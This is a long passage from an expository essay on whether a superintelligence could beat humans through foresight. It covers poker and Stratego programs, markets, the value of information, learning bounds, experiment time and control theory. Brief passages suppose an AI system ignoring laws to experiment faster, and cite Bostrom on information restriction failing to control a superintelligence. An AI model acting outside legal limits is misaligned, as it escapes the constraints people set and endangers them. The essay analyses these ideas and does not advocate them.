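People are fairly easy to predict when they choose their moves without a coin or a die. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Wang, Huang and colleagues had 52 students play 300 rounds each against a simple program, with money at stake. Most faced a version with five predictors. One guessed the student's next move from the last move alone, another from the last two, and so on up to five. In each round, the program used whichever predictor had done best over the previous five rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students. In the most lopsided match, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

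That match was not typical. On average, the program won about 37 more rounds than it lost, or 12 more per 100 played. Against a student who rolled a die, the average would have been zero, and about 95% of matches would have ended within 28 rounds of a tie.

Experts lose less to opponents that look for patterns in their play. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) tested poker professionals on two small card games with known minimax strategies. In one, the minimax strategy was to play red two-thirds of the time, but the professionals played it only 56% of the time and students 61%. Twenty-one poker players then faced a computer that looked for patterns in their last few moves. They won 49.6% of the payoffs in one game and 48.5% in the other, while perfect play would have guaranteed 50%. A better predictor might have won more from them.

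The poker players were worse at exploiting mistakes. Against a computer that made the mistake of choosing among four cards with equal probability, they won 57.5% of the payoffs, while the best reply would have averaged 62.5%. In the other game, they won only 50.9% against a similarly naive computer, well below what the best reply would have earned. An agent that can spot and punish errors therefore has an advantage over people, even people who are hard to exploit.

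Field studies give similar results. Levitt and colleagues review studies of penalty kicks in which professional footballers' choices fit the theory, and one of tennis in which players served in each direction in the right proportions but switched direction too often. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt analyse more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between their options too often. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a season, and a football team a little over half a game.

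When the right mix of moves is simple, people can protect themselves almost completely by rolling a die to choose their moves, and experienced people lose fairly little without one. But most contests that matter are too complicated for anyone to work out the right mix.

### Games too large to solve

In matching pennies, a player who tosses a coin breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. But in more complex games, Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, an equilibrium strategy wins on average whenever the opponent makes a real mistake, even if the player using it never notices.

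A simplified poker hand shows how. Anna is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. The pot contains 1. She can check or bet 1 more. If she checks, both players show their cards and the better hand wins the pot. If she bets, Ben must match the bet or fold. Her best strategy is to bet with every winner and bluff with half her losers, while Ben's is to match half her bets. Anna then averages 1.5 with her winners and 0 with her losers, or 0.75 overall.

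If Anna never bluffs, Ben can fold whenever she bets, which reduces her average to 0.5. If she never bets at all, she averages only 0.5 even when Ben decides by tossing a coin. Ben then gains a quarter of the pot from her mistake without predicting anything.

Real poker offers far more opportunities for mistakes. Heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no computer could go through them even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how their program Libratus approximated the minimax strategy. Libratus first played against itself in a simplified game that treated similar hands and bets as identical. At each decision, it kept a running total of how much better each action would have done, called that action's regret, and then chose high-regret actions more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's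 loss, if both sides' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies come within 2ε of the minimax value against any opponent. An algorithm can therefore find a nearly unbeatable strategy by reducing its regret in games against itself.

During a match, Libratus worked out the later stages of each hand in finer detail. Overnight, it calculated replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most, to close gaps they might have found. It mostly didn't try to exploit their habits, because departing from equilibrium to exploit a mistake can leave a player open to exploitation.

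In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a fixed bet that one player must make before the hand begins. If the hands were independent, a program only as good as its opponents would do this well in about one of every 5,000 such matches.

Brown and Sandholm's later program, Pluribus, played six-player poker, in which an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything. It still won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against five professionals. In another 10,000 hands, with one professional facing five copies of Pluribus, the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Renting enough computing power to calculate its basic strategy would have cost about $144.

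Poker involves so much luck that the standard errors were large even after Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove part of it. Their figures for the first match imply that Pluribus would finish a hundred-hand session ahead less than 58% of the time.

### Stratego and other games with hidden pieces

In Texas hold'em, an opponent can have only 1,326 different hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Well-funded industrial research had failed to match the best human players at Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that reached their level and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

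Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. Before each move, it generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, with likelier ones appearing more often. It plays out each candidate move against these arrangements and raises the probability of choosing the moves that do well. It then chooses its move at random using those probabilities, since predictable play would give away where its pieces are.

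Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks and 20 games to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Machines have also beaten the top human players of other games with hidden information, though by smaller margins. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game that was trained in seven days on four graphics chips.

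| Game | Human opponent | Machine's wins, losses and draws | Machine's share, counting draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Most decorated player | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189, 67, 0 | 74% |
| Generals.io | The other | 32, 18, 0 | 64% |

Luck and hidden information protect people to some extent. The best humans still take between 15% and 36% of the points in these matches, which they could not do against the best machines at ordinary chess. Sokota and colleagues explain that playing Stratego well requires so much randomising that good players beat top players more often than in chess.

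The Stratego result also shows that experts can be about equally good and still be far below the best possible play. Max Roelofs, three times the runner-up at the world championship, describes the margins between top players as razor thin because everyone has to take risks. Those margins could have suggested that the best players were close to the limit and that luck decided the rest, but an 85% score was possible against the best of them.

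### From games to real conflict

These matches show that even the best humans can fall well short of the best possible play in games with chance and hidden information. They are weaker evidence about wars, negotiations or struggles for political power. A person who played ten games of Stratego a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, and Ataraxos played roughly 900 times as many in training. It could practise that much because the rules never change, everyone knows what counts as winning, and a computer can simulate the game exactly. Sokota and colleagues expect practical uses in problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

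Nobody has such a simulator for a war. A superintelligence could build an approximate one, but it might then learn strategies that work only because of the simulator's errors. Human commanders also lack practice, since they fight few wars and no two are alike. This makes both sides worse, and we can't tell from games which it would hurt more.

Machines trained by self-play can also have weaknesses that people discover later. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft 2*, but that people learned to beat them with experience. They suggest the reason may be that the systems' training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. People might have time to find such weaknesses in a long conflict, though perhaps not in a short one, and an opponent that kept learning could correct its weaknesses.

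Outside games, people also lose much of the protection of minimax strategies, because the guarantee applies to two players with exactly opposed interests. With three or more, the others can combine against one player, and a strategy that is sensible on its own may work badly in combination with the others' strategies. In an example from Brown and Sandholm, each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the rest. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if the players choose their spots from different equilibria, they may end up close together.

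Even where the guarantee holds, the guaranteed result may be poor. Ben's best strategy in the small poker game secures him only a quarter of the pot, because Anna has better information. A country with far weaker weapons could randomise perfectly and still lose the war. Real opponents can also make moves outside the game's rules, such as bribing the person who tosses the coin.

### Markets that erase patterns

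Financial markets combine chance, opponents and hidden information. They also limit how much anyone can gain from foresight, because traders who act on a pattern weaken it. If shares reliably rose on Fridays, traders would buy on Thursdays, raising Thursday's price and shrinking Friday's gain until there was nothing left to exploit.

A simple model shows how quickly the profit disappears. Suppose that a share costs 99 and will be worth 100 tomorrow, that each 1,000 shares bought today raise the price by 0.1, and that all buyers pay the final price. If only one trader knows tomorrow's price, that trader profits most by buying 5,000 shares, which raises the price to 99.50 and earns 2,500. Buying more would reduce the total profit because the trader would pay the higher price for every share.

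| Traders who know | Shares each one buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 99.50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 3,333 | 99.67 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 909 | 99.91 | 83 |

In this model, not even a clairvoyant could earn more than 2,500 from the opportunity, because the trader's own purchases use it up. To earn more, a superintelligence would have to find many such opportunities before its rivals did. Its trades would also move prices, which could reveal to other traders that it knew something.

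The same process makes price movements look random to people, because traders have already removed most of the patterns they know how to find. The remaining movements are unpredictable to them but may be predictable to a better reasoner, just as a pseudorandom sequence looks like noise only to someone who can't work out the rule that generates it. The poor record of human traders who try to beat the market is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence could not do so.

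People have a defence in markets that resembles tossing a coin in matching pennies. An investor who buys the same small fraction of every company and holds it earns the market's average return, before costs, without predicting anything. All the other investors together must earn that same average, so if a superintelligence earns more by trading, other active traders earn less and the investor who holds loses nothing to it. The defence is incomplete because companies keep issuing new shares. To keep owning the same fraction of every company, the investor has to buy these shares at prices that better-informed sellers may have set too high.

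## Gathering information faster and choosing it better

A well-informed seller can profit from a buyer because the seller knows more and so has a lower floor. A superintelligence's lead cannot exceed the humans' headroom while both have the same information and options, but an agent that learns more before it acts lowers its own floor and can exceed that limit. AI forecasters already do this by searching recent news before they answer. How much more an agent could gain this way depends on how useful the extra information is and how long it takes to obtain.

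### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is the best expected result an agent can get with the information, minus the best it can get without it. Suppose an oil company can drill a well for 40 million, with a 30% chance of finding oil worth 100 million. Drilling would lose 10 million on average, so the company is better off not drilling. If it could find out beforehand whether there was oil, it would drill only when there was, making 60 million 30% of the time. That averages 18 million, compared with zero for not drilling, so perfect information is worth 18 million.

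Real surveys make mistakes. A survey that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is oil, indicates oil at 38% of sites, and 24% of all sites both test positive and have oil. Drilling at every positive site earns an average of

0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 = 8.8 million

For a survey that is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.4 million. Information has value only if it could change a decision, and the company would walk away whatever this survey showed, so the survey is worth nothing.

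In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to its results could reproduce the other's. For example, someone with the 80% survey could imitate the 60% survey by reversing a third of the results at random, so they can always do at least as well as someone with the 60% survey.

Often neither experiment is a noisy version of the other, and then which one is better depends on the decision it will inform. The table adds two such surveys and a second case, in which drilling costs only 10 million and the company would drill even without a survey.

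| Survey | Value if drilling costs 40 million | Value if drilling costs 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 8.8 million | 0.2 million |
| Never misses oil, but gives a false alarm at half the dry sites | 4 million | 3.5 million |
| Never gives a false alarm, but misses half the oil | 9 million | 0 |
| Always right | 18 million | 7 million |

The company should prefer the survey that never gives a false alarm if drilling is expensive, and the one that never misses oil if drilling is cheap. An agent that understands its decision better can therefore gain more from the same survey budget and instruments.

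Blackwell's result assumes that the agent can work out what the evidence implies, unlike the analyst who could not break the code. It also assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent knows. People stop betting against someone they know has a tip, so a tip can leave its owner worse off.

### How prior knowledge shortens learning

The oil company can pay for a survey before it decides, but many agents have to learn from the results of their own choices, as in a bandit problem. Russo and Van Roy (2014) showed in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* how much prior knowledge helps such a learner. They measured the learner's initial ignorance by the entropy of the best action, H. H is 10 bits if there are 1,024 equally likely candidates for the best action, and 2 bits if there are only four.

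They also defined an *information ratio*, Γ, for each round:

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained about the best action)

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the cost of each bit. If Γ never rises above some fixed value, the expected regret of Thompson sampling over T rounds is at most

√(Γ × H × T)

The proof starts from the definition of Γ, which makes the expected regret in a round the square root of the product of Γ and the information gained in that round. Over the whole game, the learner can't gain more information than H, its initial uncertainty. A sum of square roots is largest when the total is spread evenly, with a gain of H/T in every round. The regret is therefore at most T × √(ΓH/T), which equals √(ΓHT).

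With the information ratio fixed, cutting the entropy from 10 bits to 2 lowers the bound by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A learner would have to start with a quarter of the entropy to halve the bound.

Knowing how the options are related can help even more. Suppose a farmer has 1,024 seed mixtures to choose from and plants 10,000 plots one after another, each with a yield between 0 and 1. If a trial of one mixture reveals nothing about the others, Γ can be as high as 512, half the number of mixtures, which gives a bound of about 5,960. (Russo and Van Roy measure information in natural units, in which 10 bits is about 6.9.) If a mixture's average yield instead depends on five ingredients, each with a fixed but unknown effect per gram, every trial reveals something about all the mixtures. Γ is then at most 2.5, and the bound falls to about 416. Starting with 2 bits of uncertainty instead of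 10 lowers it further, to about 186.

These figures are upper limits on how badly Thompson sampling can do, and a better method might do much better. Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that took prior knowledge into account. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) explains that the limits can also be very loose, because a "blurry" idea of the best action is often enough. If a million mixtures differ only by a gram of one seed or another, identifying the best takes about 20 bits of information, but any mixture close to it yields almost as much.

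Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, later proved lower bounds of this kind. If an agent with K options can gather at most R bits about which is best, its regret in the worst case is at least proportional to

√(K × T × log K / R)

Quadrupling an agent's information therefore halves the bound, and with no information its regret grows in proportion to T. They also proved a lower bound for agents that gather at least a certain minimum of information. Like Russo and Van Roy's upper bound, it grows with the square root of the initial entropy. Constants aside, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(log K), which is about 3 for 1,024 options.

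According to these results, outside information can replace experience. An agent that enters a task late can catch up with an experienced rival by asking someone who knows, as long as its access to that information doesn't depend on its earlier actions. Shufaro and colleagues tested whether choosing when to ask helps. A small language model answered 200 multiple-choice questions and could pass some to a larger model for a fee. Its regret was 44.5 when it passed on a random half of the questions, and 38, about 15% less, when it chose which half to pass on by estimating how much information it would gain.

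### How little data an ideal learner needs

From the 1960s onwards, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed a mathematical description of the best possible use of data. His ideal learner considers every rule that a computer program could express. It gives each rule an initial weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses the rule, so simpler rules start with more weight. After each observation, the learner raises the weight of the rules that predicted it well.

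Suppose that the true rule gives an event on question t the probability pₜ, while the learner says qₜ. For yes-or-no questions, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's result as

Σ E(qₜ − pₜ)² ≤ (K ln 2)/2

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over every question there will ever be. Each term is the penalty for misjudging a probability from the rain example, so the sum is the learner's total distance above the floor. It never exceeds about 0.35 Brier points for each bit of the rule.

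The learner would therefore lose at most about 347 points from having to learn a 1,000-bit rule, even over infinitely many questions. If the rule fixed every outcome, someone who always said 50% would lose that many points in fewer than 1,400 questions and keep losing more. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, the learner converges quickly in simple environments and more slowly in complex ones.

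Whether a learner can manage with very little data depends on how much information each observation contains. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber note in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) that a yes-or-no observation can reveal at most one bit about the environment. In the worst case, even an ideal learner needs about as many such observations as it takes bits to describe the rule it is learning.

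Chernov and colleagues imagine a sequence that repeats one complicated 512 by 512 pixel colour image forever. The image contains about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's original bound would allow millions of errors. Yet any sensible learner would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. Chernov and colleagues therefore proved a bound that depends on how much of the rule is still unknown given the data seen so far. After the first look at the repeated image, almost nothing is unknown, so the total error from then on does not depend on how complicated the image is.

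In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Three frames can contain more bits than it takes to write the theory down, but almost none of those bits would help to choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's, because the two predict practically the same fall for an apple. A superintelligence might therefore think of the right theory very early and still need a telescope to confirm it.

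No program can calculate the forecasts of Solomonoff's learner exactly, so a real superintelligence could only approximate them. The superintelligence would also start with a great advantage over a learner with no experience, since anyone who has read the scientific literature already knows much of the rule. Educated people share some of that advantage.

### Seeing part of the future

Some agents can see part of what is coming, such as a factory that receives its orders a week ahead. In the paging problem, an adversary can make such a preview useless by repeating requests. *The Influence of Lookahead in Competitive On-Line Algorithms* (Albers, 1992) therefore defines *strong lookahead*, in which the agent sees upcoming requests until they include l different pages, not counting the current one.

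If the fast memory holds k pages and l is at most k − 2, strong lookahead improves a non-randomising agent's best possible ratio from k to k − l. A modified least-recently-used rule achieves this by never discarding a page that the agent can see will be requested.

To show that no rule does better, Albers constructed an adversary that uses k + 1 pages and works in phases. In each phase it requests the same l pages and then one other. If the page missing from the agent's memory is not among the l, the adversary requests that page last. The agent can see the l pages coming but not the one after them, so it has at least one fault per phase. A clairvoyant would discard a page that the adversary won't request for a while, and have only one fault in every k − l phases.

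With a memory of 1,000 pages, nine pages of strong lookahead improve the competitive ratio only from 1,000 to 991, and halving it takes 500 pages. But Boyar and colleagues showed by direct comparison that this ratio understates the benefit of lookahead.

In other problems, even strong lookahead improves the guarantee little or not at all. For the list of records that Sleator and Tarjan studied, no deterministic rule can beat a ratio of 2 unless the agent sees a number of different upcoming requests proportional to the length of the list. Albers proved that lookahead does not in general improve the best deterministic ratio for the problem of sending k vehicles to calls.

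More capacity can sometimes make up for less foresight. *On Competitive On-Line Paging with Lookahead* (Breslauer, 1995) uses two other measures of lookahead and finds that an extra page of memory brings the same benefit as an extra unit of lookahead. In a problem like this, people could match a better-informed rival by buying more memory.

### The time that tests take

Many facts about the physical world come only from experiments, and an experiment can take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is. If each discovery depends on the one before, the total time is at least

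number of confirmations in sequence × time per test

Suppose a new technology needs five such discoveries and each test takes two years. An agent that always tests the right idea first needs ten years. A team whose ideas are right one time in five needs about 50 years if it tests them one at a time. If the team can afford to test five ideas at once, each with the same chance of success, it needs about 15 years. People can therefore make up for much of their poorer judgement by running more experiments in parallel, but nobody in this example can finish in less than ten years.

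Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this limit. His agents test hypotheses one at a time, and some hypotheses become testable only after others have succeeded. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would succeed, the chance of picking a successful one is

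β + (1 − β)r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. With these values, the superintelligent agent is at most nine times as fast as the ordinary one, and it comes close to that limit only when successful hypotheses are rare. If 10% of hypotheses are successful, it is about five times as fast. In a simulated physical field, where each test took 100 units of time, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units on average. The same agent took 9.4 units in a digital field, where each test took one unit.

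Luuk also argues that a large lead over people doesn't imply rapid progress. He compares two versions of an easier task. In the first, the superintelligent agent took 12 steps and was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent. In the second, he added three useless hypotheses for every real one. The superintelligent agent then took 13 steps, but its lead grew to 7.5 times because the ordinary agent had slowed down.

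The ninefold limit follows from the values Luuk chose for β, so it isn't evidence of how large a real lead would be. His model also assumes that each test settles only one hypothesis. Finding one faulty part among about a million by testing them one by one would take half a million tests on average. If a single test can show whether a chosen half of them includes the faulty one, 20 tests are enough. The searcher can plan all 20 in advance and run them at the same time, so the search takes no longer than one test. An agent that designed experiments this well could be many thousands of times faster than one that didn't, but only in fields where such tests are possible.

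An agent can also act without waiting for confirmation. Luuk replies to this idea with the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. He counts a claim as knowledge only after an experiment has confirmed it, but a decision-maker doesn't always need that much certainty. An agent confident enough that no likely result would change its plan gains little or nothing from the experiment and can go ahead. Reaching that confidence would take longer in medicine, where reasoning from theory often fails. Luuk notes that toxicity tests take weeks to months and clinical trials take years.

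### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Trial and error helps an agent only if it can recover from its errors. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 every day forever, the other leads to a place that gives nothing, and the agent can't come back from either. With no clue which door is which, any agent chooses wrongly half the time, so its expected regret after T days is T/2. Its expected regret per day stays at 1/2, however intelligent it is. Solomonoff's learner would do no better, even though it would soon predict its daily reward almost perfectly.

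For this reason, no learner can guarantee low regret in every environment. The usual guarantees assume the agent can recover from any mistake. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and gives the agent a mentor instead. The agent keeps enough of its most likely theories to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. If it thinks the mentor might do much better, it lets the mentor choose.

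Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. With enough caution, it will also very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. Vanessa Kosoy's regret bound for environments with irreversible mistakes, which they mention, also requires an expert mentor.

Both results depend on a mentor who already knows which actions are safe. A superintelligence attempting something entirely new would have no such mentor. It could rehearse in simulations or on a small scale, and might make fewer fatal mistakes than people would, but it couldn't be sure of avoiding them all. If it avoided everything unprecedented, it would also miss the benefits of new methods.

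### Amodei's limits and the replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the returns to greater intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He listed five things that limit them:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and experiments on them often have to follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
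- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict some chaotic systems much further ahead than people already do.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws forbid some experiments, and people may be slow to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks that, over time, intelligence can get around many of these limits, though not the laws of physics. Researchers might replace a slow animal trial with a quick test on cells, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. He expects faster progress but not an overnight transformation, and guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

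Others think the limits are weaker. Luuk cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligence could infer so much from little evidence that withholding information would be an unreliable way to control it. Solomonoff's bound supports Bostrom only where people have failed to interpret evidence that already exists. Nobody has data, for example, on the effects of taking a new drug for twenty years until someone has taken it that long, although a good enough theory of the body might predict some of them.

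Narayanan and Kapoor think the human constraints are stronger than Amodei suggests, and expect people and organisations to take decades to adopt AI. Such constraints also had a large effect in Luuk's simulations. When he added steps that needed slow authorisation, the superintelligent agent's lead in the digital field fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The agent had wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting made up a larger share of its total time.

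The five limits do not affect every contest equally. A slow cell culture delays both people and a superintelligence, but a law against risky experiments delays only those who obey it, unless locks or guards physically prevent the experiments. An AI system that ignored the law could therefore learn some things faster than people who obeyed it, even if it was no better at choosing experiments.

### Large AI searches in 2026

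The speed of the outside world matters least when the data already exist but nobody has had time to go through them. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, or roughly ten years of work for one person.

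There is a dispute over how much of the discovery was Claude's own. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), CNN quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

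If people did guide the agents, the search shows how quickly AI can look through data but not how well it can choose where to look. Speed alone would still be an advantage over a team without such agents. But the databases could not reveal everything about the enzyme system, whose function was still unknown in early October.

Protein design also combines fast computing with slower laboratory work. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. The models could not predict exactly which designs would work, so researchers had to test them. Because researchers can test many proteins side by side, the failed designs add more to the cost of materials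 than to the time needed. A medicine based on one of the successful designs would still need clinical trials, which take years.

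## Control, reserves and influence in place of foresight

Researchers who can test many protein designs at once don't need to predict which ones will work. An agent can also use *feedback control*, which means repeatedly observing a system and correcting it instead of predicting its whole course. Nobody can predict which way an upright broom will fall if left alone, but a child can balance one on an open palm by watching it and moving the hand. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann from around 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control."

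If von Neumann was right, a limit on prediction need not limit what an agent can achieve. But control has its own requirements, some of which don't depend on intelligence.

### How many bits it takes to hold a system steady

Suppose a ball is meant to follow a set path, but any error in its position grows fivefold with each step, as in the pinball example. A controller can push the ball before each step but can't see it. At each step, a camera sends the controller one of M possible messages.

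At first, the controller knows only that the error lies within some range. If each message identifies which of M equal slices of that range contains the ball, the remaining range is 1/M as wide. The controller then pushes the ball by the amount that would move the middle of that slice onto the path, and the next step stretches the remaining range fivefold. Each round multiplies the range by 5/M, so the range shrinks only if M is greater than 5. This means the camera must send more than log₂ 5 bits per step, or about 2.3.

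This is an example of the *data-rate theorem*. If a system's errors grow by the factors λ₁, λ₂, … per step in different directions, a controller can hold it steady when it receives more bits per step than

Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

where the sum includes only factors greater than 1. Errors that grow fivefold in one direction and double in another require about 3.3 bits per step. Errors that shrink by themselves require none.

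Real systems also suffer random disturbances. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers a controller that receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step. It proves that if uncorrected errors grow fivefold per step, six is the fewest possible messages that can keep the system stable, even if some disturbances are very large. The controller regularly checks whether the error has escaped the expected range and, if so, searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again.

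When no disturbance is larger than some amount B, the largest error that can persist is B/(1 − 5/M).

| Possible messages per step | Bits per step | Largest lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6 B |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 B |
| 16 | 4 | 1.5 B |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1.005 B |

A thousand times more precision added only about four bounces to the pinball forecast, but with control, a few bits per step keep the ball on its path for as long as the messages arrive. Extra bits soon stop helping, because nobody can correct a disturbance before it happens, so the error can always reach B. A superintelligence would therefore have an enormous lead over people whose sensors fell just short of the threshold, but only a small lead over people whose sensors were comfortably above it.

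Better reasoning cannot replace the missing bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that the same minimum applies to the information a sensor captures. If the sensor captures less than this, no later processing can keep the errors bounded.

These results are for linear systems, in which an error grows by the same factor whatever its size. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* cites work that extends the formula to other systems that stay close to a balance point. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that a similar calculation for a system such as a walking robot does not automatically give the true threshold.

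### What looking adds to acting

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a more general limit, which also covers chaotic systems. They measured control by how much entropy, or uncertainty about the system's state, the controller removes. A controller that observes the system before acting can remove at most

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

where ΔH_open is the most that any controller could remove without looking, and I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore removes at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

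Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that wants it off can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look at the lamp first, it achieves nothing, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off. If its sensor is wrong 11% of the time, looking provides half a bit. The lamp then ends up off 89% of the time, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty.

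Touchette and Lloyd point out that a controller doesn't need information when its action forces every starting state into the same final one. A controller that can cut a system's power, for example, doesn't need to observe the system first, and an engineer who lines a river with concrete doesn't have to predict how its course would have shifted. The power to force an outcome can replace knowledge for people as well as for a superintelligence, and whichever side has more of that power needs less foresight.

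### Steering chaos with small nudges

In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke described a method for steering a chaotic system into regular motion with small pushes, as von Neumann had hoped to do. Small disturbances have large and unpredictable effects in such systems. In lectures five years earlier, the physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that von Neumann was mistaken and that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, since a small push only turns it into different chaotic motion.

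The method relies on the infinitely many repeating paths that a chaotic system typically contains. All of these paths are unstable, so the system passes close to one, drifts away and later passes close to another. The controller chooses a path, waits until the system comes near it, and then makes tiny changes to some setting of the system, each just large enough to cancel the drift.

Dubé and Després demonstrate the method on a simple chaotic rule,

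xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

with r set to 3.8. If x is exactly 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737, it stays there forever. But any error is multiplied by −1.8 at each step, so an error of 0.0001 exceeds 0.1 after 12 steps. Raising r by a small amount δr raises the next value of x by about 0.194 δr. To cancel an error e, the controller therefore needs

−1.8e + 0.194 δr = 0, or δr ≈ 9.3e

For an error of 0.0001, this means changing r by about 0.02%. Dubé and Després held x in place for 2,000 steps without ever changing r by more than 0.1%. They then released it and held it on other repeating paths, one after another.

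Controlling a system with small nudges can involve a long wait. Dubé and Després start correcting only when x is within 0.0001 of its target. If x visited every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the average wait would be 5,000 steps. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) describes slow convergence as a drawback of using so little force. An agent that knows the system well may not have to wait for it to approach the target by chance, because *Targetability of chaotic sets with small parameter perturbations* (2010) proves that, under certain conditions, small changes can steer a chaotic system to any state in its neighbourhood.

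The controller also has to keep measuring x. In this example the data-rate formula gives log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits per step. Touchette and Lloyd show that a controller that changed r without observing x would only add to the disorder.

Researchers soon used such methods on magnetic ribbons, lasers, chemical reactions, convection in fluids and irregular heartbeats. Dubé and Després list noise, long waits and slow changes in the system as the main difficulties. They consider the brain the greatest challenge, and report that early euphoria about controlling it gave way to scepticism. These methods can, with little effort, select a path that the system already contains, but they can't create a new one.

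### Weakening a simulated cyclone

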